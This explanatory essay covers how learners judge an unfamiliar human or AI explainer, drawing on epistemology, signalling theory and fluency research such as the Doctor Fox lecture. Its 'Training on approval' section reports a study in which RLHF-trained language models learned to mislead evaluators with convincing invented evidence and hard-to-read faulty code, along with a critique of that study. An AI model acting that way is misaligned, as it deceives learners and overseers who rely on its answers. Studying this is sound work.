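# How learners judge the competence of an unfamiliar explainer, human or AI

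## The problem of judging someone who knows more than you

People learn most of what they know from others, through teachers, books, videos and, increasingly, AI tutors. Anyone new to a subject has to decide how much to believe an explainer (a person or program that teaches the subject) before knowing enough to check the explanation. Philosophers have discussed this problem since Plato, and psychologists study how people handle it in practice.

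A student in the first weeks of a statistics course might read a newspaper poll that puts support for a new tax at between 48 and 54 percent, with "95% confidence", and wonder what the 95% means. The presenter of a popular video says there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 48 and 54. The student's AI tutor says the 95% describes the method, which would produce an interval containing the true figure in about 95 of every 100 such polls, and is not the chance that this particular interval contains it. The tutor is right by the standard textbook definition, but the student can't tell that from the two explanations, because the student is a novice, someone who knows too little about the subject to judge most claims in it directly.

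The student could be judging the explainer's competence (how often their statements on the subject are right), skill at explaining (how well they get an idea across, true or false), or honesty (whether they are trying to tell the truth). The presenter of the video may be an honest and gifted teacher and still repeat a mistake learned from a lecturer years ago.

In *Experts*, a handbook chapter on how laypeople identify experts, Grundmann observes that expertise is neither necessary nor sufficient for good teaching. Astrology, phrenology and alchemy all had successful teachers, whose pupils applied the lessons to new cases and went on to teach others. A stricter test would require that the pupils gain real knowledge, but only someone who already has that knowledge could apply the test.

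Honesty matters less in this example than in much of life. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent. They consider deception a greater danger than incompetence in communication generally, because speakers' and hearers' interests so often differ, but they make an exception for cases like parents teaching their own children. A statistics lesson is fairly close to that exception, because although plenty of people gain by seeming to know statistics, hardly anyone gains by misleading a stranger about confidence intervals.

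### The circle, and Goldman's way out of it

To judge the tutor's competence, the student would have to compare its answers with the right ones, which it takes a statistician to know. Socrates raises the same puzzle in Plato's *Charmides*, asking whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Scientists avoid this problem by checking a colleague's claims against their own opinions. Novices have few opinions to check against, and Grundmann adds that these may be false, since true theories often strike laypeople as absurd. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on an expert is "blind".

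Alvin Goldman (2001) replied in *Experts*, the paper that set the terms of the modern debate, that Hardwig had overlooked a second kind of reason. The student does not have the statistician's reasons for a claim about confidence intervals, but may still have reasons to think that one explainer's grounds are better than the other's. Jurors are in this position when two eyewitnesses contradict each other. They did not see the crime, but they can find out who was at the scene and who has poor eyesight.

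Goldman calls his version the novice/2-expert problem. Can a novice, while remaining a novice, justifiably find one of two putative experts more credible on the question at hand, and on what basis? "Putative" is there because neither of them may be an expert. An expert, for Goldman, has a substantial stock of true beliefs in the field, far more than most people have, together with the skill to work out true answers to new questions. He lists five sources of evidence:

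1. The arguments that the two offer, and especially whether one of them keeps answering the other's points and gets no answer in return.
2. Agreement from other experts, which adds weight only so far as they did not simply copy their opinion from one another.
3. Appraisals by people in a position to certify experts, including the degrees and licences they award.
4. Interests and biases, as in a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, where 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions and only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors did.
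5. Track record, which a novice can sometimes read because a claim that only an expert could make today, such as the date of an eclipse, is plain to everyone when the day comes.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five, and warns that quick, smooth replies can come from coaching as easily as from knowledge. He calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". Comparing arguments is especially awkward for the statistics student, who can type the presenter's claim into the AI tutor and get a rebuttal within seconds. The presenter recorded the video last year and never hears the rebuttal, so the tutor appears to win the argument whether or not its answer is right.

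### Trust by default or trust with reasons

A learner usually hears only one explainer. Whether the learner may simply believe that explainer is an older dispute among philosophers, who call learning from another person's say-so "testimony." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the two main positions. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker's testimony reliable, that do not ultimately rest on testimony, and must have no standing reason to think the testimony false. Non-reductionists don't require positive reasons and hold that the hearer has a presumptive right to believe until a reason for doubt turns up.

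Default trust and reductionism both handle some cases badly. Suppose aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. A reader has no particular reason to doubt or believe the report, so default trust would allow believing it, which seems foolish. Claims by an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website raise the same problem. Reductionists have trouble explaining why three-year-olds are entitled to believe their parents, whose statements they cannot have checked often enough, and why a traveller who asks a stranger the way to the hotel seems perfectly justified in following the directions. Some philosophers combine the two positions. Jennifer Lackey's version requires that the speaker actually be reliable and that the hearer have just enough reason to make the belief not irrational.

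If default trust is right, the student may believe the video on first viewing, and only the presenter is at fault for the resulting mistake. Reductionism instead requires the student to have evidence first that the presenter is reliable, such as correct explanations of averages and percentages, which the student already understood from school. A line under the video about the presenter's doctorate is not enough on its own, because it is also testimony.

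The dispute matters much less once the tutor contradicts the video. Goldman points out that a hearer may start with some right to believe each of two speakers but cannot, all things considered, have the right to believe both when their claims conflict. On either theory, the student then needs evidence about the explainers. A learner who never consults a second explainer may never discover a conflict that calls for this evidence.

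Sperber and colleagues ask both what people do when they listen and what they are entitled to believe. They propose that humans have mental mechanisms for *epistemic vigilance*, which guard against the risk of being misinformed by others. This vigilance is compatible with trust, but not with blind trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people don't fear collisions partly because everyone pays some attention to the people around them.

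Some experiments seemed to show that people believe first and check later. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave participants statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues answer that what a Monishna is made no difference to the participants' lives. When other researchers repeated the design in 2005 with statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Three-year-olds also prefer informants who have been right before.

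Beginners have trouble judging an explainer because they know too little to check the content well, not because they are gullible by nature. People are vigilant towards both the content of a message and its source, and they check content by comparing it with what they already believe. In the statistics example, that check misleads beginners because the presenter's mistaken reading of "95%" sounds more natural than the correct one. They then have to rely on their judgment of the source, which people often base on quick general impressions. In a 2006 experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, participants rated strangers' competence from photographs of their faces. Ratings after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.52 with ratings made without a time limit. Impressions of competence evidently form fast, but the experiment did not test whether they are accurate.

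*Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) compares Goldman's list with the mechanisms of vigilance that the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has collected from experiments. The two lists largely match. People do give weight to past performance, majority opinion, a speaker's incentives and the quality of arguments. The paper also criticizes Goldman and his successors for writing for an ideal novice, who is as competent and unbiased as ignorance allows, whereas real novices differ a good deal in how well they assess a message or its source.

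### Does it take an expert to use the list?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's five sources are the right things to look at, and that people do look at them. He denies that a novice can use them well enough to settle a real dispute, because each one leads back to a question for experts. A practised debater can outshine a genuine expert in front of a lay audience. Agreement counts only if the experts are suitably independent of one another, and a novice would have to know glaciology, for example, to judge how far a glaciologist should defer to colleagues. A novice who relies on the people who certify experts must decide which certifiers to trust. Each side in a dispute accuses the other of corrupt interests. Levy illustrates the problem with track records using a car mechanic. If new brake pads work, that is evidence that the mechanic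 can fit brake pads, but poor evidence that the old ones needed replacing.

That last example also applies to an AI tutor. A worked solution that ends in the right number shows that the tutor can calculate, but not that it picked the right statistical test for the data.

Levy compares the novice who applies the criteria to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert in one field who passes judgment in another. Such experts are unreliable outside their own field, and the novice has even less basis for judgment. He argues that people really use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a crank institute comes to trust its fellows just as conscientiously as someone who trusts universities comes to trust the people they employ. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, likewise concludes that the public is not equipped to judge disagreements between experts.

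Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher who works in Goldman's tradition, applied criteria of this kind to the climate debate in 2011. She argued that a layperson with internet access and basic research skills can reach a reliable verdict, for example by noticing which side evades peer review. Levy answers that well-funded sceptics can mimic most such signs. Grundmann, who is less optimistic than Anderson, thinks skill in debate has no substantial weight as evidence and track records help only in fields whose predictions a layperson can later check. He still thinks laypeople should first treat membership of the scientific community as a minimal sign of expertise, unless something shows that its standards have broken down, and then follow the consensus within it. Levy could fairly say that this rule extends existing trust, but a student who already trusts university textbooks needs nothing more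 to solve the problem of the confidence interval.

The better reply to Levy, for a learner's purposes, is that he has in mind public disputes that persist, often because somebody works to keep them going. He grants that the criteria help in easier cases, but says that people have usually already applied the useful ones, which isn't true of a student who met the AI tutor on Monday. Statisticians also agree on the textbook definition of a confidence interval, and no industry pays to confuse the public about it. Levy's objection still applies where specialists disagree, as they do over whether to use confidence intervals or a rival method, and a beginner cannot always tell a settled question from an open one. It also applies to anyone whose starting points are bad. Levy's only advice to them is to trust better. He would rather change the environment so that the signs people go by match real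 reliability, much as trade associations once did for buyers who no longer knew the seller.

### Whether an AI tutor's answer is testimony

The discussion so far has treated the tutor as a speaker, but one could equally treat it as an instrument, like a thermometer, which people rely on because it responds to heat in a regular way. Freiman (2024), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, rejects both models and proposes a third category, technology-based beliefs. The instrument model recognizes that the source is not human, but it focuses on how people perceive signs and indicators, while a tutor produces sentences with content to assess. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, stays closer to the instrument model, with an account based on make-believe that also connects chatbots to the study of scientific instruments. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*,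 a 2026 master's thesis, suggests modelling AIs as if they were human testifiers without claiming that they are.

Much of the disagreement is about what it takes to assert something. Sperber and colleagues write that people who assert something commit themselves to providing genuine information, and that the hearer's recognition of this commitment is meant to be a motive for accepting the information. *AI Assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) requires that the speaker's outputs have the function of describing how things are, and that the people who deal with the speaker be able to sanction it. A language model that has had only its first training on text fails the first requirement. A model trained further for correctness may meet it, which leaves the second requirement as the obstacle. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take a middle position and class chatbots as "proto-assertors".

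Another approach is to look for a human behind the output. Butlin and Viebahn allow that people can use an AI system to make assertions by proxy, roughly as a company does through a spokesperson. According to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, most researchers on the subject similarly hold a chatbot's owners responsible. The paper itself argues that users cannot make sense of their conversations without holding the chatbot responsible, so philosophers must either widen the notion of responsibility or conclude that AI utterances are not real speech.

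On what philosophers call the assurance view of testimony, a speaker who tells a hearer something guarantees that it is true, and this guarantee is part of what justifies the hearer's belief. If nobody guarantees a tutor's answer, the student therefore lacks an important part of the justification for believing it. The usual objection is that an eavesdropper receives no guarantee, yet seems to have just as good a reason to believe the remark as the person it was meant for. If so, an answer that nobody guarantees can still be good evidence, provided that the tutor is usually right on such questions.

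With an AI tutor, the student still loses some reasons for trust. A presenter who gets confidence intervals wrong in public may damage their reputation, so presenters have a reason to check their work. A language model has no such stake, though the company that sells it does. The case for trusting by default is also weaker. Thomas Reid, who defended default trust in the eighteenth century, based it on a human disposition to tell the truth, and that argument does not apply to a program. Questions about honesty have to be put to the people who trained the tutor and profit from it. If neither the company nor a school takes responsibility for what the tutor tells its pupils, a student's only reason to believe it is how often it has been right.

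## What a cue is worth, and what faking does to it

A student who has just met a tutor cannot know how often the tutor is right, and has to go by cues. A cue is any feature a learner can observe and use to infer competence, such as a degree or a smooth delivery. It is useful only to the extent that competent explainers show it more often than incompetent ones. The *likelihood ratio*, which measures this, is the share of competent explainers who show the cue divided by the share of incompetent ones who do. If the ratio is 1, the cue carries no information about competence.

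Suppose that half of the people who make statistics videos are competent, and that 80% of the competent presenters and 40% of the rest have a polished delivery. (These numbers are invented.) The likelihood ratio of polish is 80/40, or 2. A learner can update with one multiplication:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio

Polish raises the odds that a presenter is competent from 1:1 to 2:1. Of 100 presenters, 40 competent ones and 20 incompetent ones are polished, so 40 of the 60 polished presenters, or 67%, are competent.

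Suppose presenters can now buy polish, and 60% of the incompetent presenters who lacked it do. The share of incompetent presenters with polish rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76%, and the likelihood ratio drops to 80/76, or about 1.05. Of the 78 presenters who now have polish, 40 are competent, so a learner who sees polish should be only 51% confident that the presenter is competent. The polished videos look the same as before, and a learner who still relies on the old ratio will be 67% confident.

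Rough delivery also becomes a weaker sign of incompetence. Before the sale, 10 of the 40 unpolished presenters were competent (25%), and afterwards 10 of 22 are (45%). If the competent presenters who lacked polish bought it at the same rate as the incompetent ones, the cue would keep slightly more of its value, and a polished presenter would have a 55% chance of being competent.

The starting odds matter as much as the cue. If only one presenter in five is competent, the original ratio of 2 turns odds of 1 to 4 into 1 to 2, so a polished presenter is still more likely than not to be incompetent. Several cues together can be stronger evidence. Two separate cues, each with a ratio of 2, multiply to 4, which raises a 50% chance of competence to 80%. But the ratios can be multiplied only if the second cue adds something that the first did not already imply. When one piece of software supplies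 both the smooth wording and the tidy structure of a script, the learner should count them as one cue.

### When a cue stays informative

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence worked out when a signal can keep its value even though everyone would like to send it. His main example was education as a signal to employers. For an explainer's cue to keep its value, showing it must cost incompetent explainers more than they would gain from being believed, and competent explainers less. Then only competent explainers have a reason to show it.

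An expensive signal doesn't help a learner judge competence if everyone pays the same for it. Renting a studio costs a good statistician as much as a bad one, so it shows only that the presenter has money. People often assume instead that expense itself makes a signal honest. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed something similar in 1975 to explain ornaments such as the peacock's train, which he thought only a fit bird could manage to carry. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, call the hypothesis erroneous and trace how it became accepted anyway.

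Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the two ideas against each other with 196 students in Budapest. A computer secretly made each sender "high" or "low" quality. The sender picked one of two symbols, and a receiver who saw only the symbol decided whether to hand over a resource. The resource was worth 1,200 forints to every sender, but receivers earned money only by giving it to high-quality senders and refusing the rest. In some rounds, choosing the stronger symbol cost low-quality senders an extra 1,500 forints and high-quality senders an extra 200. In those rounds, 71% of signals were honest, compared with 56% when the extra cost was 1,500 forints for both types and 49% when the two symbols cost the same.

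It made no significant difference whether high-quality senders paid for the stronger symbol, used it free or received money for it. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same conclusion mathematically. A child who gets a good grade loses nothing by reporting it, and the parents can still believe the report because making it would be a worse trade-off for a child who failed. But a cue that meets Spence's condition is informative, not conclusive. Even under the best conditions in the experiment, receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time.

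For the statistics student, the most useful cues are therefore ones that are easy for people who know the subject to produce and hard for others to fake. A statistician can answer a new question about confidence intervals in a minute. Someone who doesn't understand them would need weeks of study to do so reliably, and by then would know the material.

### Two kinds of cost

An incompetent explainer who fakes a cue may have to put in effort to produce it, such as hours spent rehearsing a lecture, and may face a penalty if somebody exposes the pretence. A cue that takes no effort to produce can still be reliable if the penalty is severe and likely enough.

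When experimenters altered the horizontal facial stripes of a cooperative fish, other fish attacked the ones whose stripes were now misleading. According to *Real-time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, fish with artificially darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as untouched fish. In the theoretical model in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, only punishment keeps senders honest. Harsh enough punishment succeeds, but some deception persists when punishment is milder.

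Whether a human explainer gains from faking competence depends on the penalty for exposure multiplied by the chance of exposure. Suppose a presenter gains 100 from being believed, uses 10 to look expert and would lose 500 if exposed. Faking leaves the presenter 40 ahead on average if the chance of exposure is 10%, but 60 behind if it is 30%. An anonymous presenter, who can abandon the account and open another, might lose only 20 if exposed. Faking would then leave the presenter 84 ahead on average, even with a 30% chance of exposure.

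This is why anonymous and one-off explainers largely escape the penalty. Somebody has to notice the error and connect it to a person who has future dealings to lose. A stranger who answers one question on a forum and never returns has none. Even well-known pretenders can go unexposed for a long time. Fuhrer, Cova and colleagues (2021), in *Pseudoexpertise*, describe Stéphane Bourgoin, whom French media treated as a leading authority on serial killers for some thirty years before an investigation showed that he had invented much of his past. They suspect that pretenders whose status is already secure can often dismiss criticism as jealousy.

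The company behind an AI tutor has a reputation to lose, but each lesson takes place in private. If a popular video gets confidence intervals wrong, a statistician may say so in the comments. When an AI tutor makes the same mistake, usually only the beginner who asked sees it.

The theory also covers people who aren't pretending. The presenter who sincerely repeats an old lecturer's mistake isn't trying to deceive anyone and isn't held back by fear of exposure. If such people can acquire polish easily, it loses its value to learners as it does when people fake it.

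### What AI does to the price of a signal

Writing used to be a fairly good signal because it took time. The best field evidence that generative AI has changed this comes from Freelancer.com, where people post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal engaged with the particular job, and the site's click records to estimate how long the applicant had spent on the proposal.

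Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, applicants who spent longer on their proposals tailored them better to the job, and employers valued the tailoring. A proposal tailored one standard deviation better than average improved the chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, since it predicted whether the freelancer would finish the job with a five-star rating. In data from spring and summer 2024, the same advantage was worth a price cut of only $14.85, and tailoring no longer predicted a good result.

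Proposals written with the site's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, those that took longer scored lower. Effort still predicted success after ChatGPT, but employers couldn't see it and could no longer infer it from the text.

Galdin and Silbert also used a model fitted to the earlier data to simulate a market in which written proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hire the ablest fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed this happening in a real market. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found no change in overall hiring or job completion in the months after the tool's launch, though they regard this as preliminary.

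They agree with Galdin and Silbert about the signal itself. In more than five million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs on the same site, the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52% once the AI tool was available. It fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Applicants who wrote their own letters therefore lost part of the benefit of that work, because employers could no longer be sure who had done it. Employers also gave 22% more weight to applicants' reputation scores when deciding whom to contact, which is sensible but puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Because both studies draw on one website and cover programming jobs, they support each other less strongly than studies of two separate markets would.

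Learners probably adjust more slowly than these employers did, because employers find out whether the job got done. Cui and colleagues saw the largest drop among employers who had recently hired for similar work. A student who learned the wrong meaning of "95% confidence" may not discover the mistake for years.

A freelancer who uses an AI's prose in a job proposal still has to write the code, but a presenter who reads out an AI's script on confidence intervals may get a correct explanation along with the polish. The 51% in the worked example assumes that people who acquire polish remain as incompetent as before. If the scripts are mostly right, polished videos could become more reliable on average. Polish would still do little to help learners tell good explanations from bad ones, because an AI can write both equally smoothly. The same applies to an AI tutor's own answers, which can be just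 as smooth when they are wrong.

### Training on approval

A tutor can acquire convincing cues without anyone intending to fake them. Companies commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and training adjusts the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters approve of what looks right to them, so where they can't tell a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one, the training rewards both.

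In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from two small models, before and after training, without revealing which were which. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with reward models based on human judgments. The other model wrote short programs, and they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, as a stand-in for a hurried human check. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, with the story in front of them, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program.

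Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely moved. On items that the models got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators became much easier to fool:

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
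| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators kept up their effort, spending about as long on the later answers and slightly longer on the programs. The trained model's invented evidence was more convincing, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the simple tests the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less.

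Later work casts doubt on the size of the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training cut the stories so short that they estimated 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model received none of the story text. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it may learn to sound correct instead. When the three researchers fixed the setup for the general reward model, using a newer language model that could process whole stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with no sign of the original problem.

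When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose, which suggests that the original result was fragile. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story on purpose to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

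The critics are more convincing about well-run training by a large laboratory, where nobody would knowingly hide the story from the judge. A tutor trained on its own pupils' ratings is a different case, because a beginner who gives a thumbs-up to an explanation of confidence intervals has nothing to check it against, much like a reward model that wasn't given the story. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in real products trained on user feedback. A company can avoid much of the danger by rewarding answers that experts or automatic checks have confirmed. Neither paper measured how strongly pupils' ratings would distort a present-day tutor.

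### Ranking the cues

Fuhrer and colleagues tentatively suggest how pretenders imitate the kinds of evidence on Goldman's list. Pretenders point to the number of their publications, and they accuse real experts of conflicts of interest while boasting of their own independence, which is easy when nobody has a reason to fund them. They can also simplify more boldly than experts do, because they don't have to stick to the truth.

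The table below orders the main cues from easiest to hardest to fake for an incompetent person who can use AI to prepare. The order and the labels are reasoned from Spence's condition, not measured. A cue that is hard to fake may still be rare or hard for a beginner to read. People and AI tutors differ most in live argument, where a person needs knowledge or good coaching to answer objections, while an AI can produce a fluent reply to any objection within seconds.

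| Cue | Cost of faking for an incompetent person | Cost of faking for an unreliable AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | Very low | Very low |
| Simple, tidy explanation | Very low: leaving out the hard parts takes no knowledge | Very low |
| Claim to be independent | Very low | Very low: its maker need only write the sentence |
| Polished text or video | Low, and falling | Very low |
| Large body of work | Low, now that AI can write most of it | Very low |
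| List of references | Low, unless someone looks them up | Very low, unless someone looks them up |
| Praise or agreement from others | Medium: reviews are for sale, but independent experts are harder to win over | Medium, though other AI systems may share its errors |
| Degree or official post | High if the learner confirms it with the institution, otherwise low | Medium: it can hold neither, but its maker can seek a respected partner |
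| Holding its own in live argument with an expert | High without coaching | Low |
| Right answers to questions that the learner picks and can check | High if the person answers unaided | High for unfamiliar questions, low for standard textbook ones |
| Long public record that outsiders have checked | High | High if outsiders chose the questions and the maker has not since changed the model |

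## Judging by fluent and confident delivery

A smooth, confident manner is one of the easiest cues to fake, and it is the first one a learner notices. The statistics student who opens the video hears how the presenter talks before seeing any credentials or references. Psychologists use *fluency* to mean both smooth, easily followed delivery and the feeling of ease it gives the listener.

People who find a lesson easy to follow tend to conclude that the teacher is good and that they have learned the material. Serra and Magreehan (2016), in *Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students' Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor*, explain that people can't inspect their own memory directly, so they infer its state from cues such as ease. Those cues can mislead them. In some laboratory studies, people predicted that they would remember words in large print better than words in small print,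 but remembered both about equally well. Serra and Magreehan warn that such effects often disappear when each person sees only one version, so they may reflect people's beliefs about print more than any feeling of ease. Researchers therefore need to test lectures separately.

### The Doctor Fox lecture

In 1970, an actor gave a guest lecture to a group of American university teachers taking a course about teaching in the health professions. The organisers introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on mathematics and human behaviour. He spoke for an hour on game theory in the education of physicians, a subject he knew nothing about, and took questions for another half hour. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly, who published the study in 1973, had him turn a short popular article on game theory into a talk full of invented terms, contradictions and irrelevant jokes.

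More than 90% of that audience found the lecture interesting and well organised, according to *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors* (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, 2016). Nobody reported suspecting a hoax. Two more groups watched a film of the lecture and also rated it favourably, bringing the total audience to 55. Naftulin and his co-authors concluded that students' satisfaction "may represent little more than the illusion of having learned".

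"The Doctor Fox Lecture" provides no direct evidence that listeners believed they had learned anything, because they were never asked. They weren't tested either, and no comparison group heard a duller delivery or a lecture with sensible content. The questionnaire allowed only "yes" or "no", which inflates approval if people tend to agree with whatever they are asked. Fox's impressive introduction may also have earned him some of the praise.

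Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several groups of students and dealt with these weaknesses in turn. They offered six-point scales, reversed the wording of the questions, warned students about the tendency to agree, and left out the introduction. They also showed it to students who had taken a course in game theory. Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, reports that Fox got good ratings every time. But when Peer and Babad asked students whether they had learned anything, most said no.

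Kurtz reports that "almost all" of the students said they had not learned anything. Strømsø (2016) looked more closely at the results in *Forførende entusiasme*, a Norwegian review of forty years of research on the lecture, and found that about 30% thought they had learned something. Peer and Babad declare educational seduction "ruled out" in their subtitle, which is too strong if nearly a third of an audience believes it has learned from nonsense. Still, most students evidently enjoyed the lecture without being fooled about how much they had learned. Those who already knew some game theory recognised that the content was meaningless and still found Fox engaging.

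The original study became famous partly because scholars took it on trust. Another researcher wrote to 70 authors who had cited it, and of the 48 who replied, only five had watched the film. Babad had cited it without seeing the film, and changed his mind about the research when he saw it.

The first follow-up with a proper test came in 1975, when Ware and Reed Williams had the same actor record a lecture of about 20 minutes in six versions. He covered many, some or few of the relevant points, and delivered each amount of content in both a lively and a flat style. Students learned more from the fuller lectures and from the lively ones. But when the delivery was lively, they rated the lecturer equally well no matter how little he covered.

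Strømsø describes a 1982 reanalysis of these experiments in which Ware and Herbert Marsh split the overall rating into five parts. They found that lively delivery mainly raised the score for enthusiasm, while the score for the lecturer's knowledge depended on the content. Only content made a difference among students who expected a reward for doing well on the test, while delivery affected both ratings and test results among the rest. A learner who has a reason to care about the material, and who specifically judges how much the lecturer knows, may therefore be less swayed by delivery than the original account suggests.

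A review of 12 such experiments, also from 1982, concluded that lively delivery had a substantial effect on ratings and a much smaller one on learning, while the amount of content affected learning more than ratings. In *The Dr. Fox Effect*, a short commentary from the 1970s, Knight suggests this is because student ratings concentrate on how the teacher relates to the student and tend to ignore how either of them relates to the subject.

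### The same words, spoken well and badly

The Fox experiments changed the jokes and anecdotes along with the delivery. In 2013, Shana Carpenter and colleagues kept the words identical by having an instructor record a one-minute explanation of the sex of calico cats twice from the same script. In one video she stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other she hunched over her notes, stumbled and paused awkwardly. On qualities such as knowledge and preparation, students rated the first video an average of 4.2 out of 5 and the second 1.5.

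The students then predicted how much they would remember. Those who had seen the halting version predicted their recall fairly accurately, while those who had seen the fluent version expected to remember about twice as much as they did. Actual recall did not differ significantly between the groups. In a second experiment, students got the script to study after the video, and seeing the fluent version did not measurably reduce the time they spent on it.

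One minute is too short for anybody to get bored, so Carpenter and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2016 with a 22-minute animated lecture on signal detection theory, which deals with telling a real signal from background noise. Students heard the instructor but did not see her. The slides and script were the same in both versions, and only her voice changed. The three experiments differed mainly in how long students waited before a 20-question test:

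| When students took the test | Predicted score (fluent / halting) | Actual score (fluent / halting) |
|---|---|---|
| About a minute later | 62% / 62% | 66% / 65% |
| Ten minutes later | 44% / 48% | 56% / 62% |
| The next day | 63% / 57% | 60% / 52% |

Only the difference in actual scores on the next day was statistically significant. This time the average predictions hardly depended on delivery, so the illusion of learning had mostly gone. But in all three experiments, students who heard the fluent version still rated the instructor as significantly more knowledgeable, even though she said the same things in both versions.

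In the third experiment, most students said they had based their predictions on the difficulty of the material or their own ability. Among those who had relied heavily on the instructor, the 12 in the fluent group were clearly overconfident, but the 21 in the halting group were not. The result is tentative with so few students, but it fits the 2013 finding, since a one-minute video of a woman talking to a camera offers little besides the instructor to base a prediction on.

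Later experiments mostly agree. *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning* (Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) used a 31-minute lecture with the instructor in view. Students who saw the fluent version thought they had learned more, but did no better on a test, whether they took it immediately or a day later.

In *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students' Online Learning*, Witherby and Carpenter had students watch the 22-minute lecture on their own computers, where a dull speaker might lose their attention more easily. Fluent delivery again raised students' ratings of the instructor and their feeling of having learned, without significantly changing their test scores. In one experiment, the slides were also faded to imitate a poor connection. Students noticed, but rated the instructor and their own learning no differently.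 They may have realised that the bad picture wasn't the speaker's fault, or the clear sound may have been enough for them to follow the lesson.

Across all five experiments with this lecture, students given the fluent version scored an average of about 2 percentage points higher on the test, weighting each experiment by its number of students. With about 590 students in total, chance could easily produce a gap of that size, but the data are also consistent with a true benefit of up to 5 points. The experiments therefore don't establish that fluent delivery has no effect on learning.

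### When better delivery does teach more

Two more recent projects did find that delivery affects learning. In *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020) tried to replicate the 2013 study. In three experiments, students watched a video, predicted their score and wrote down what they could remember, then did the same with a second video. Fluent delivery generally raised their predictions for both videos, but it also helped them remember more, so the higher predictions were at least partly justified.

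*Teacher's nonverbal expressiveness boosts students' attitudes and achievements* (Tikochinski, Babad and Hammer, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 1,465 participants in six samples. Lively gestures and other nonverbal expression led to higher ratings and consistently better results, up to a level that no group exceeded. Results among students of the inexpressive teacher varied widely with their motivation. These students also reached that level when the researchers offered an incentive for excellent performance or presented the teacher as highly prestigious.

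That last result helps reconcile the studies. If lively delivery works mainly by holding attention, it should help bored students a great deal and motivated ones very little. The 1982 reanalysis found the same pattern with rewards. Participants who watch a lecture on signal detection for course credit may have more reason to concentrate for 20 minutes than someone idly browsing videos at home. But attention doesn't explain every difference, because Wilford and colleagues started from the same design as the 2013 study and got a different result.

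Over a whole term, students have much more than delivery to go on. Serra and Magreehan surveyed 606 students in 25 sections of an introductory psychology course with 14 instructors. Students who rated their instructor as more fluent also rated the instructor as more knowledgeable and thought they had learned more of the course, even after the researchers allowed for their grades. The correlation between fluency and final grade was only 0.13, so fluency accounted for less than 2% of the variation in grades. The fluency score measured more than style, because it included questions about how well the instructor explained ideas and answered questions.

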